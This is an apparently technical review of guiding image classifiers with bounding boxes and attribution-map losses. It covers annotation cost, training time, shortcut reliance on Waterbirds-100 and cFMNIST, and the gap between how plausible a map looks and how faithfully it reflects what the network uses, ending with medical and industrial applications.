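Compared with ordinary training, guidance also requires people to draw boxes on training images and the computer to calculate and differentiate an attribution map in every training step. In the main benchmark, every training image had boxes. Rao and colleagues also tested how far they could reduce both the annotation and the computing.

### Boxes on 1 percent of the images

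On VOC, 1 percent of the training set is 25 images. Guidance with boxes on only those images raised the EPG of a B-cos network by up to 23.0 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5 points. With boxes on 10 percent of the images, Rao and colleagues got results close to those with full annotation on all three types of network.

VOC has 20 classes, so 25 images are barely more than one per class. A network can hardly learn each class's typical background from so few examples. It probably learns something more general, such as giving less weight to an object's surroundings. This might also explain why IoU improved so little, since a high IoU requires the map to match each box's outline, which varies with the object and its pose.

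The count of 25 covers only the training images. In the main benchmark, Rao and colleagues chose checkpoints by their F1, EPG and IoU scores on validation images, of which VOC has 2,510. EPG and IoU require boxes. If they chose the 1 percent models the same way, a developer with boxes for only 25 images couldn't repeat the procedure and might end up with a worse model.

The network also had labels for all 2,501 training images and was pretrained on ImageNet. Guidance may work less well when the whole dataset is tiny. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained small networks on 50 drawings of triangles that pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from such triangles. A penalty on input gradients, as in RRR, lowered average accuracy from 71.3 to 59.6 percent. Their method, which trains the network's internal features to resemble those of the masked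 image, reached 83.3 percent.

### Why the guidance weight has to rise

An image without boxes contributes to the classification loss but not to the localization loss. If the code averages both losses over the whole batch, annotating 1 percent of the images instead of all of them makes the average localization loss 100 times smaller. Multiplying λ by 100 restores the balance. Rao and colleagues give this reason for using larger weights when few images have boxes:

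| Loss | Weights with boxes on all images | Weights with boxes on few images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |
| L1 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |

The energy weights for limited annotation are exactly 100 times larger than those for full annotation, which suits the 1 percent case. At 10 percent, a factor of 10 would be enough, but Rao and colleagues list only one set of weights for limited annotation. Guidance at 10 percent was therefore probably stronger than with full annotation, which may have helped it do almost as well.

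Larger weights restore the average strength of guidance but make it uneven across batches. With 64 images per batch and boxes on 1 percent of them, about 53 percent of batches contain no annotated image, and in the rest, one or two annotated images have a very strong effect. Placing annotated images in every batch would spread the guidance more evenly. When Ross and colleagues did this with their 5 × 5 images, they needed far fewer annotations.

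Sauter and colleagues confirmed on COCO that a small share of boxes improves localization. But one percent of COCO is about 740 images, so this is a much easier test than 25 images on VOC. The trend was also less regular, with EPG rising more and F1 falling more at 10 percent than the results at 1 and 100 percent would suggest. They suspect the change of dataset caused this, but they ran each model only once. They also list the same weights for all three shares, so the strength of guidance may have varied along with the number of boxes.

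### Loose boxes

Annotators work faster if they don't have to place each edge exactly. To imitate loosely drawn boxes, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 or 50 percent and tested on the original boxes. As the training boxes grew, models trained with the L1 loss performed steadily worse, while the performance of models trained with the energy loss hardly changed. The pattern was clearest for the B-cos network but also appeared for the standard network and the X-DNN.

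The difference follows from what each loss demands inside the box. Suppose that both the width and the height grow by a fraction p, so that the area grows by a factor of (1 + p)². The L1 loss is lowest when the map fills the enlarged box evenly. Measured against the original box, such a map has

EPG = IoU = 1 / (1 + p)²

This is 0.83 for p = 0.1, 0.64 for p = 0.25 and 0.44 for p = 0.5. As the network's L1 loss falls, its score approaches these poor values.

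The energy loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the attribution map lies entirely on the bicycle, whether the box is tight or loose. A larger box lets more maps reach this minimum. Training doesn't push the network to use the added margin unless that helps classification, but the loss no longer penalizes a shortcut there, such as a person standing right next to the bicycle.

On COCO, Sauter and colleagues found that energy-guided models still improved consistently with boxes enlarged by 50 percent. Models guided with the L1 loss fell below the baseline on both EPG and F1 once the boxes were enlarged by 25 percent. The drop in F1 makes sense because the L1 loss rewards the network for using the added margin as evidence for the object, even though the margin often contains something else in a crowded photograph.

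Rao and colleagues conclude that the energy loss is highly robust to annotation errors, but they tested only boxes that were too large. A box that is too small could do more harm. If it cuts off the front wheel of a bicycle, the energy loss treats that wheel as background and reduces the attribution on it. The same happens to a second bicycle that the annotator overlooked. Annotators who work quickly should therefore draw generous boxes and cover every object of the class.

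### Masks against boxes

If a few annotated images are enough, it may be practical for a developer to outline the objects exactly instead of drawing boxes. Sauter and colleagues tested this on VOC with a B-cos network guided at the input, comparing exact object masks on 8 percent of the training images, about 200, with boxes on 8 percent and on all of them. Both box-trained models did better than the mask-trained one. Sauter and colleagues take this as a sign that boxes are preferable because they include some useful context around the object. In their discussion, though, they call the results with 8 percent masks and 8 percent boxes comparable.

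The weaker wording seems better, because one training run per setting can't distinguish a small difference from chance. The comparison also used a single guidance weight (λ = 0.05), which can have a different effect with masks than with boxes. An exact mask covers less of the image than a box, so more of the attribution map counts as misplaced and the gradients of the energy loss change. A fair test would tune λ separately for masks and boxes, repeat the runs, and report X-SegEPG.

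For everyday photographs, the experiment gives no reason to draw masks instead of bounding boxes when using the energy loss. Masks may still be worthwhile with the L1 loss, which would then no longer reward attribution on the pavement between a bicycle's wheels. They may also be worthwhile when a known shortcut lies inside the box.

### Annotations from another network

A trained network can also produce the annotations. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, trained a "teacher" network on images without the shortcut, equal to 1 or 10 percent of the training data. They marked the places in the remaining images where the teacher's input gradients were smallest, and penalized a second network for using them. On chest X-rays, the 1 percent teacher was almost as useful as the 10 percent one. On knee X-rays, the results depended heavily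 on the network and on the threshold for marking a pixel. Instead of drawing annotations, people must find images without the shortcut, which requires knowing what the shortcut is.

Other methods use no annotations. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes several that train a network to keep its attributions stable or consistent with its predictions, but warns that such a network may rely on meaningless regions. Training for consistency alone doesn't specify which regions matter, so a network could still use the rider to recognize a bicycle.

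### Why guidance slows training

Because of double backpropagation, guidance at the input roughly doubles the number of heavy operations in a training step, by Etmann's count. The slowdown that Zhang and colleagues measured for the RRR loss was larger. They used batches of 16 images of 224 by 224 pixels on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory:

| Network | Steps per second, labels only | Steps per second, RRR | Slowdown | Memory, labels only | Memory, RRR |
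|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 38.5 | 12.5 | 3.1 times | 2.5 GB | 3.2 GB |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 times | 4.4 GB | 9.2 GB |
| VGG-16 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 times | 4.4 GB | 9.7 GB |

Counting operations leaves out the time for storing and moving intermediate results, which may account for part of the gap. But the slowdown affects only the guided part of training. In the VOC benchmark, the baseline trained for 300 epochs and guidance added 50. If a guided epoch takes three times as long as an ordinary one, those 50 epochs take as long as 150 ordinary ones, half the baseline's training time.

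Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the extra computation by penalizing the network's activations in the marked regions instead of its gradients. The forward pass computes the activations anyway, so training ran at nearly its normal speed. But like the original RRR loss, this penalty uses one set of marks for all classes, so it works better for a text label in the corner of an X-ray than for a photograph with several labeled objects.

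### One class per image

To avoid a backward pass for every class in a photograph, Rao and colleagues pick one true class at random per image in each step. If an image has c true classes, the expected localization loss is

E[L_loc] = (1/c) · Σ_k L_loc,k

where the sum runs over those classes. On average, the network therefore gets the same guidance as if the code computed every map and took the mean, but with more variation from step to step. Over 50 epochs, each class in a photograph with three classes gets its turn about 17 times. Rao and colleagues found that this works well, though they don't report a comparison with computing every map.

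*Learning from the Right Regions* instead computes a map for every annotated class in an image. It averages the losses within each class, then across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With random sampling, classes that appear in many images have the most influence on the guidance. The paper limits the computation by using Grad-CAM near the end of the network. For its transformers, it also treats the Grad-CAM channel weights as constants when it differentiates the loss, which avoids second derivatives. The loss can then change the features that make up the map but can't directly change their weights. Localization still improved on all three transformers.

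### Guidance at deeper layers

Guidance at a deeper layer shortens the extra backward pass but acts on a coarser map, so Rao and colleagues tested whether it also improves the detailed map at the input. They guided B-cos networks at different depths and measured the EPG of the input map. Guidance at the second of the three intermediate layers gave similar gains to guidance at the input and made training 1.7 times faster. Guidance at the third made training up to twice as fast, with similar EPG.

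The structure of B-cos networks suggests why this works. The contributions add up to the class score at every layer, and a cell's contribution in an intermediate layer comes only from the pixels in its receptive field. If the cells with high contributions lie on the bicycle, most of the pixels behind them should lie on or near it. This argument is weaker for later layers, where each receptive field covers much of the image, and for standard networks, whose bias terms break the exact sum. Sauter and colleagues left this experiment out because of the computing it required, so the evidence comes from the original study alone.

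### A worked budget

The following budget is for a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 labeled everyday photographs. Tao and Shokri cite crowdsourcing prices of 1.2 cents for labeling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing boxes on it. The training times assume 50 epochs of a ResNet-18 at the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, with guidance at the input and code that skips the attribution map when a batch has no annotated image. The energy weight is the middle value from the benchmark, divided by the share of images with boxes.

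| Images with boxes | Cost of boxes | Energy weight | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 14 minutes |
| 100 (1 percent) | $3.60 | 0.1 | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 (10 percent) | $36 | 0.01 | 36 minutes |
| 10,000 (all) | $360 | 0.001 | 42 minutes |

With 16 images per batch, about 15 percent of batches contain an annotated image when 1 percent of the training images are annotated, and 81 percent do when 10 percent are annotated, so training time rises quickly at first and then levels off. Trying three guidance weights would triple the time for each guided row. Drawing boxes on 1,000 validation images to choose the weight and the checkpoint would add $36.

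At these prices, annotating 10 percent of the training images is a sensible start, and even full annotation is affordable. The number of images to annotate matters more if only experts can draw the boxes. If an expert costs $120 an hour and needs one minute per image, annotating 1 percent of the training images costs $200, 10 percent costs $2,000, and all of them cost $20,000. Annotating the 1,000 validation images would cost another $2,000, ten times as much as annotating 1 percent of the training images.

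## Does the guided classifier rely on the object, or does only its map change?

Boxes and extra training time reliably improve the attribution map, but developers usually want a classifier that depends less on the background. Plausibility, which EPG and IoU measure, is how well a map agrees with human annotation. Fidelity is how well it agrees with what the network uses. If a network recognizes bicycles by their riders, a map that highlights the bicycle has high plausibility but low fidelity.

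A localization loss rewards an attribution map only for being plausible, meaning that it highlights the object, such as a bicycle. This improves the classifier if the map stays faithful to what the network uses during training, because the network then has to use the bicycle for the map to highlight it. The loss doesn't enforce this condition, and a small example shows how badly it can fail.

### A perfect map for a classifier that uses the background

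Suppose a network has only two inputs. The first, o, is 1 if the picture contains a bird of any kind and 0 if it doesn't. The second, b, describes the background and runs from 0 for land to 1 for water, with 0.5 for plain gray. The network computes

h = 2 · ReLU(b − 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(b − 0.75)

f = ReLU(o − 2(1 − h)) − ReLU(o − 2h)

and predicts "waterbird" if f is positive and "landbird" if f is negative. The value h is 0 for land and 1 for water, and it is flat near both. Any bird on water therefore gets f = 1, and any bird on land gets f = −1. The kind of bird plays no role, because neither input records it.

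If all training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, this network classifies every one correctly. For a waterbird on water, the derivative of f is 1 with respect to o and 0 with respect to b, because h is flat there. For a landbird on land, the derivatives of the landbird score, −f, are also 1 and 0. All the attribution therefore lies on the bird, so EPG is 1 and RRR* is 0. The L1 loss is also 0 if the bird fills its box. None of these losses would then push the network to change during training.

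The gradient correctly shows that a slight change to the background has no effect on the score, but it doesn't describe larger changes such as swapping water for land, which reverses the score. B-cos maps have a similar limitation. Their contributions add up exactly to the class score, but the weights W(x) that multiply the bird's pixels depend on the whole image, so in principle the map can attribute to the bird's pixels a score that the background determined.

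Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but it can move a network partway toward one, and the map used in training would not show this.

### Tests that tell the two apart

Other tests do expose the example network. The table gives its score for several kinds of test image.

| Test image | f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | Waterbird (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | Landbird (wrong) |
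| Landbird on water | 1 | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Either bird on gray | 0 | Undecided |
| Water or land without a bird | 0 | Undecided |

The most direct test breaks the link between shortcut and label, as Decoy MNIST does by randomizing the gray squares in its test images. In the bird example, the network misclassifies every bird on the "wrong" background. The test needs images in which the shortcut varies independently of the object, so someone has to know or suspect what the shortcut is.

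Another approach is to show the object and the shortcut separately. The network can't distinguish the two kinds of bird on plain gray, so it doesn't use the bird's appearance. The background affects its prediction only when a bird is present. The network therefore favors neither class on empty backgrounds, and that result alone could wrongly suggest that it ignores the background.

A developer can also compute maps with an attribution method that the training didn't use, but it has to work differently from the one used in training. For the waterbird on water, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference attributes 0.93 of the score to the background and 0.07 to the bird, because the path from 0 to 1 crosses the steep part of h. Input times gradient wouldn't reveal the problem, because it multiplies the input by the same zero derivative.

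Perturbation tests measure fidelity by erasing parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and recording when the prediction changes. In the example, the map ranks the background as irrelevant, yet replacing water with land reverses the prediction. These tests assess the map more than the classifier, because an accurate map of a network that relies on the background would pass.

### Waterbirds-100

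Rao and colleagues tested whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background with Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every landbird in the training images is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. The original validation set also contained mismatched images, but Rao and colleagues removed them because using them to choose a checkpoint would leak information about the test. Sauter and colleagues count 4,795 training images, 600 remaining validation images and 5,794 test images.

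The guided networks had boxes for about 48 training images, a random 1 percent of the set. Rao and colleagues tested only the energy and L1 losses, both with a guidance weight of 0.05. The guided results are averages over four runs and the baselines over two. The last column is the mean of the two columns before it, and all figures are percentages.

| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Mean |
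|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, baseline | 37.2 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| B-cos, input, energy | 40.4 | 56.1 | 48.3 |
| B-cos, input, L1 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 44.1 |
| B-cos, final layer, energy | 41.0 | 53.1 | 47.1 |
| B-cos, final layer, L1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 41.9 |
| X-DNN, baseline | 39.8 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| X-DNN, input, energy | 47.0 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| X-DNN, input, L1 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| X-DNN, final layer, energy | 42.5 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
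| X-DNN, final layer, L1 | 45.1 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Standard, baseline | 39.6 | 53.7 | 46.7 |
| Standard, input, energy | 42.4 | 47.9 | 45.2 |
| Standard, input, L1 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| Standard, final layer, energy | 56.1 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| Standard, final layer, L1 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

Rao and colleagues highlight the result for the B-cos network guided at the input. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4 percent to 56.1 percent with the energy loss and to 51.1 percent with the L1 loss. They call this the worst group, but the network was less accurate on landbirds on water, where the energy loss raised accuracy only from 37.2 to 40.4 percent and the L1 loss left it nearly unchanged at 37.0 percent.

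Accuracy on one group alone can mislead, because a network could do better on waterbirds on land just by predicting "waterbird" more often, which would lower its accuracy on landbirds on water. Something like this may have happened to the B-cos network guided at the final layer with the L1 loss, which gained 6.0 points on one group and lost 2.9 on the other. Averaging the two groups' accuracies largely cancels such a shift. This average rose in 11 of the 12 guided configurations, so guidance usually made the predictions depend less on the background.

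The exception is the standard network guided at the input with the energy loss. Guiding this network at the input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7 percent to 47.9 with the energy loss and 51.1 with the L1 loss. The L1 loss more than offset this drop with a gain of 6.5 points on landbirds on water, but the energy loss did not.

Most of the guided networks still relied heavily on the background. There are only two classes, so every wrong prediction on a mismatched photograph is the class that matches the background. Mean accuracy below 50 percent on these photographs means that the network's predictions matched the background more often than the bird. Only the standard network guided at the final layer averaged above 50 percent. On photographs with matching backgrounds, the B-cos network's average accuracy was about 98 percent with or without guidance. Energy guidance at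 the input reduced the accuracy gap between matched and mismatched photographs from 58 to 50 percentage points.

The B-cos network guided at the input clearly had the best maps on VOC, but it is not the best configuration here. Guidance at the final layer may work well for the standard network because only averaging and one linear layer follow, so reducing a background cell's attribution directly reduces its contribution to the score. At the input, a network has more ways to change its gradients without changing its predictions on images with very different backgrounds.

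A second experiment gives better evidence that the masks changed the classifier's behavior. Rao and colleagues reversed the task, asking the network to recognize land or water, and used the area outside the box as the mask. The two tasks have identical labels on the training images, so the bird-guided and background-guided networks differed only in their masks. With the energy loss at the input, the background-guided B-cos network recognized the land in 62.8 percent of the photographs of waterbirds on land, up from 56.6 percent for the baseline. It therefore gave the answer corresponding to "waterbird" for only 37.2 percent of these photographs, compared with 56.1 percent for the bird-guided network. Extra training or general regularization can't explain this 19-point difference.

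Sauter and colleagues had to rewrite the code for the Waterbirds experiments and trained each B-cos network only once, but their results are close to the originals:

| B-cos network | Waterbirds on land, original | Waterbirds on land, reproduction | All test images, original | All test images, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.4 | 40.5 | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
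| L1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

In the reversed task, the energy loss again raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, from 59.5 to 63.1 percent, but the L1 loss lowered it to 57.2 percent. Sauter and colleagues also picked one photograph of a waterbird on land at random and found no notable improvement in its map. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that the sample maps in papers may be better than typical ones.

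Guidance can probably do more than these results show. The weight of 0.05 is the lowest that Rao and colleagues used for the energy loss with few boxes on VOC, and 48 boxes is a small number. But as with RRR, validation images with the shortcut intact help little in finding a better weight.

### Three kinds of shortcut

Waterbirds-100 has one kind of shortcut and no measure of fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues applied all four kinds of test to the same networks. Their dataset, cFMNIST, places Fashion-MNIST clothing items at random sizes, rotations and positions on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The network classifies the item into one of ten classes, and the mask covers the item exactly.

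The shortcut is a colored square in the upper left corner in one version of the dataset, the type of background photograph in another, and a color tint over the whole image in a third. In the training images, the shortcut matches the label with a probability of 50, 80 or 95 percent. One test set keeps this probability, while the other assigns the shortcut at random, which gives a match 10 percent of the time. Each version has 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test set. The networks are a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

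Neither of the attribution losses they tested is exactly one of the losses in the VOC benchmark, but both are close relatives. Each starts from the absolute input gradient for the true class, summed over the color channels and normalized to a map Ã. The first, called invariance, adds up Ã outside the mask. If the normalization makes Ã sum to one, then

L_inv = Σ (1 − M) · Ã = 1 − Σ M · Ã

The last sum is the share of the attribution inside the mask. Invariance is then the energy loss, computed on absolute attributions instead of positive ones, plus a constant.

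The second loss, called alignment, uses the cosine of the angle between the map and the mask, treating each as one long list of numbers:

L_align = 1 − cos(Ã, M)

The alignment loss reaches zero only if the map is even across the object and zero elsewhere, which is also the target of the L1 loss. The two losses differ on imperfect maps. For the 4 by 4 maps compared earlier, the alignment loss is 0.03 for Q, 0.20 for S, 0.22 for P and 0.50 for R, whereas the L1 loss ranks S last. The cosine involves squared attributions, so the alignment loss penalizes the weak haze in S only lightly, much as RRR* does.

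Dembinsky and colleagues compared these with two objectives that use the mask to edit the training images. Sufficiency trains the network to classify the object alone, with all other pixels set to the dataset's mean color. Uncertainty covers the object with a circle and trains the network to give every class the same probability. The circle hides the object's outline, which would otherwise reveal the class. A fifth variant combines all four objectives.

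The unguided networks used the shortcuts, as intended. As the link between shortcut and label grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the link intact and fell on those with random shortcuts. The table shows the largest average gain from guidance within each group of objectives, in percentage points.

| Objectives | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Share of attribution on the object |
|---|---|---|
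| Attribution losses (invariance, alignment) | +1.6 | +14 |
| Image editing (sufficiency, uncertainty) | +4.8 | More modest |

The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues report, for each objective and dataset, the guidance weight with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images. A developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have those images. The comparison between objectives is still fair, because all of them had the same advantage. Weak guidance doesn't seem to explain the small effect of the attribution losses, since low weights already shifted the maps and higher ones added little.

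Sufficiency helped most with the colored square and with backgrounds strongly linked to the label, because the edited images no longer contain these shortcuts. It helped less with the color tint, which also covers the object and so remains after editing. Invariance and alignment were more competitive on the tint, though their gains were still small. Combining all the objectives did not produce the sum of their separate gains.

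The tests on separated inputs gave a similar ranking. Dembinsky and colleagues take a network's accuracy on images with only the object and subtract its accuracy on images with only the shortcut. Sufficiency improved this difference most reliably for the squares and the strongly linked backgrounds, while the attribution losses had smaller and less regular effects. But the object-only test images have the same mean-colored surroundings as sufficiency's training images. Part of its lead may therefore come from training on that format, just as a network trained with the energy loss has an advantage on EPG. The test with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem.

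Dembinsky and colleagues' results are limited evidence against guidance in general, because they applied the attribution losses only to input gradients of standard networks. On Waterbirds-100, guiding the standard network at the input also did little, while guiding it at the final layer raised the mean accuracy on mismatched photographs by about 10 to 12 points. Nobody has yet run the cFMNIST tests with guidance at the final layer or with a B-cos network.

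### What happened to fidelity

To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues used the decaying degradation score (DDS). They erase an image in n steps, once starting with the pixels that the map ranks lowest and once starting with those it ranks highest. Let ℓ_i be 1 if the prediction is still the original one after i steps in the first order, and 0 otherwise, and let m_i be the same for the second order. Then

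DDS = Σ_i (ℓ_i − m_i) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

If a map is good, the prediction should change early when its top-ranked pixels are removed first, and late when they are removed last. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight, so with steps of 5 percent of the pixels, the first step counts about six times as much as the tenth.

The attribution losses improved DDS in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps of the ResNet-18, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered DDS. When backgrounds matched the label 95 percent of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy on random shortcuts and reliance on the object, but DDS fell for all six attribution methods tested. When colored squares were equally predictive, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but DDS also fell.

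Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case training increased the map's focus on the object more than the network's reliance on it. That is possible, but DDS can also fall when the map is perfect. Suppose one network relies on a square that covers less than 5 percent of the image, and its map ranks the square first. The prediction changes at the first step if the square is removed first and at the last step if it is removed last, so DDS is 5.51, almost the maximum. Another network relies on an object that covers 20 percent of the image and keeps its prediction until half of the object is removed. Its map ranks the object first, which is equally accurate, but the prediction does not change at the heavily weighted first step, so DDS is only 4.51.

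A lower score after guidance may therefore mean that the map became less accurate or that the classifier became harder to disrupt. DDS is better suited to comparing two maps of the same network than to comparing a baseline model's map with a guided model's. Dembinsky and colleagues also caution that high fidelity doesn't show that a classifier is good, since if the classifier relies on the colored square, a map that highlights the square scores well.

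### Using masks to edit the training images

The success of sufficiency raises the question of why a developer who already has masks should use any localization loss instead of using the masks to remove the background from some training images. Removing the background is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. It doesn't require differentiating a gradient, and it changes what the network can learn from, whereas a localization loss changes only what the map should look like.

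Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on ordinary photographs. Averaged over six combinations of dataset and network, accuracy was 67.6 percent when training used plain backgrounds and 67.3 percent when it used backgrounds from other photographs. RRR averaged 66.9 percent, the L1 loss 65.5, a penalty on Grad-CAM attributions outside the mask 65.2, and training on labels alone 64.2. Much of the improvement over training on labels alone comes from ResNet-101's large gain on Saliency-Bench.

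Chen and colleagues' own method did better still, with an average of 68.6 percent, although it led in only three of the six combinations. It divides the image into 50 regions and searches for a few that together support the prediction. For a set of regions S and true class y, the search maximizes

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | everything except S visible)

If the top-ranked region lies mostly outside the mask, F for that region becomes a penalty. To reduce this penalty, the network must become less confident when it is given only that region, or more confident when the region is missing. A second penalty limits the contribution of further regions outside the mask. Regions inside the mask incur neither penalty, and both penalties apply only to images that the network already classifies correctly with more than 75 percent confidence.

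Although Chen and colleagues present this method as an attribution constraint, it works partly like augmentation because it trains on the network's predictions for edited images. Flattening the gradient wouldn't satisfy the constraint. In the earlier two-input example, setting hidden areas to zero and applying a sigmoid to f to get a probability gives F = 1.23 for the water and 0.77 for the waterbird. The method would therefore rank the background first and penalize it, while the gradient-based losses would not.

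These accuracy figures don't show what the networks rely on, because the test photographs probably contain the same shortcuts as the training photographs. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on only those images for which the attributed region overlaps the object, which is more informative about the maps. In five of the six combinations, RRR, the L1 loss and the Grad-CAM penalty all lowered this accuracy compared with training on labels alone. For the transformer on ImageNet-S, it was 88.2 percent with labels alone and 83.6 percent with the L1 loss, even though more maps overlapped the object. After guidance, a map on the object was usually a weaker sign that the prediction was right. Chen and colleagues warn that the set of images differs between models, so the drop may partly reflect harder images entering the set.

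Editing works best with exact masks, because a box around a bicycle still includes the pavement between its wheels. Cut-out objects on plain colors look unlike the photographs the classifier will be used on. Removing the background doesn't remove a shortcut that lies on the object, as the color tint shows. Training on isolated objects also discourages the use of helpful context, as a very high EPG does.

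### When the masks mark the true causes

Doubts about the link between maps and generalization predate these experiments. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), which Dembinsky and colleagues cite, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues studied image classifiers with misleading cues in particular locations. Guidance could help when the test images differed from the training images, but even then better localization did not necessarily improve accuracy. Guidance could also hurt when the test images didn't differ.

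One reply is that guidance works if the masks mark what determines the label. An annotator's box is only a guess about this, and a bad guess trains the network to ignore useful evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues partly accept this reply, citing work by Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) on locating crack tips in images of materials. There, the target map comes from the physical stress field around the crack rather than someone's impression of what looks relevant. They write that even losses on attribution maps can be useful in such cases.

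However, correct masks are not enough. In cFMNIST, the clothing item alone determines the label and the masks cover it exactly, yet the attribution losses barely raised accuracy. The map also has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) make this argument in *VisFIS*, the source of the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues tested. They expect a more plausible map to go with better predictions only if the map is also faithful.

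This condition is hard to guarantee, because training on a map can reduce the map's fidelity. The practical safeguard is to collect some test images in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, and to avoid using them for training or for choosing the guidance weight. A few hundred can be enough to detect a large effect. With 200 waterbirds on land, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gain of 13 points like the one on Waterbirds-100 would be easy to distinguish from sampling noise.

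## Do the gains carry over to medical and industrial images?

Localization losses also improve attribution maps on chest X-rays and on photographs of glass bottles, mostly with small changes in classification performance. It's less clear whether the guided networks rely less on shortcuts, because none of the four main studies tested them on images where a shortcut no longer matched the label.

Three of the studies use chest X-rays. *Attri-Net* and *Learning from the Right Regions* guide classifiers that detect several findings in the same image, while *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) trains a separate classifier for each disease. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) guides classifiers that separate intact bottles from defective ones.

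| Study | Images | Map | Localization loss | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attri-Net* | CheXpert, ChestX-ray8 and VinDr-CXR, five findings each | Class-specific map inside the network, absolute values | 1 − share inside the mask | Energy |
| *Learning from the Right Regions* | VinDr-CXR, 14 findings | Grad-CAM, only values of at least half the peak | 1 − share inside the boxes | Energy |
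| Faruqui and Dubey | VinDr-CXR, seven yes-or-no tasks | Grad-CAM, top half of the pixels set to 1 | 1 − share inside the boxes | Energy |
| Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues | MVTec-AD bottles | Mean activation of the last convolutional layer | Mean squared difference + 0.5 · (1 − cosine) | L1 |

The thresholds change what the energy-type losses penalize. The loss in *Learning from the Right Regions* does not penalize background attribution below half the peak. Of the toy maps compared earlier, S, which has faint attribution across the whole background, has a loss of 0, and P, which has a single stronger leak, has a loss of 0.25. The plain energy loss, by contrast, is higher for S than for P.

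### When the map is part of the decision

Most guided networks compute a score first and a map afterwards. *Attri-Net* reverses this order. For each disease, a generator network draws the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease, and a second network pushes it toward realistic changes by trying to tell the edited images from real ones. A linear classifier then sees only the changes, averaged over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels:

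p_c = σ(Σ_i w_i · m_i)

Here m_i is the average change in block i, w_i is its learned weight, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the sum into a probability. The sign of a change shows whether a pixel gets brighter or darker. Either can indicate disease, which is probably why the loss uses absolute values.

If guidance removes the changes outside the mask, their terms also disappear from this sum. A penalty on input gradients doesn't guarantee this, since a network can flatten its gradients and still use the background. But the generator takes the whole X-ray as input, so it could respond to a text label in the corner by drawing larger changes over the heart, and the map would still look perfect. Guidance therefore acts directly on the last step of the decision and only indirectly on the earlier steps.

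The next table gives the EPG score, which the study calls disease sensitivity, followed by the AUC. "Partial" means most training images had only approximate masks.

| Network and guidance | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net, none | 0.207 / 0.873 | 0.158 / 0.779 | 0.075 / 0.789 |
| Attri-Net, partial | 0.400 / 0.848 | 0.327 / 0.774 | 0.156 / 0.773 |
| Attri-Net, full | – | – | 0.204 / 0.782 |
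| B-cos, none | 0.259 / 0.866 | 0.235 / 0.757 | 0.089 / 0.836 |
| B-cos, guided | 0.279 / 0.839 | 0.247 / 0.754 | 0.075 / 0.828 |

Partial guidance roughly doubled Attri-Net's EPG on all three datasets. The B-cos network, which gained the most on everyday photographs, hardly improved here, and on VinDr-CXR it got worse. The researchers conclude that Attri-Net is particularly suitable for guidance. That may be right, but the two networks differ in much more than where the attribution map sits in the network.

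A more controlled experiment suggests that supervising a map can improve localization even when the classifier doesn't use that map. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a gate, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies the network's last features before classification. The loss compares the gate with the object's bounding box, but the researchers score localization on a separate Grad-CAM map. On bird photographs, a score based on box overlap rose from 0.584 to 0.715. When they trained the same gate but let classification bypass it, the score still reached 0.683, about three quarters of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes to the features that the gate and the classifier share. Supervising the class activation map directly gave a score of 0.769, but accuracy fell from 74.9 to 73.7 percent.

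### How strong the guidance has to be

*Learning from the Right Regions* tests guidance weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on four networks. Its main localization measure, All-Saliency Precision (ASP), is essentially an EPG score: the share of a class's total Grad-CAM attribution that lies inside that class's boxes. Unlike the loss, ASP has no threshold. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all images and findings before computing F1.

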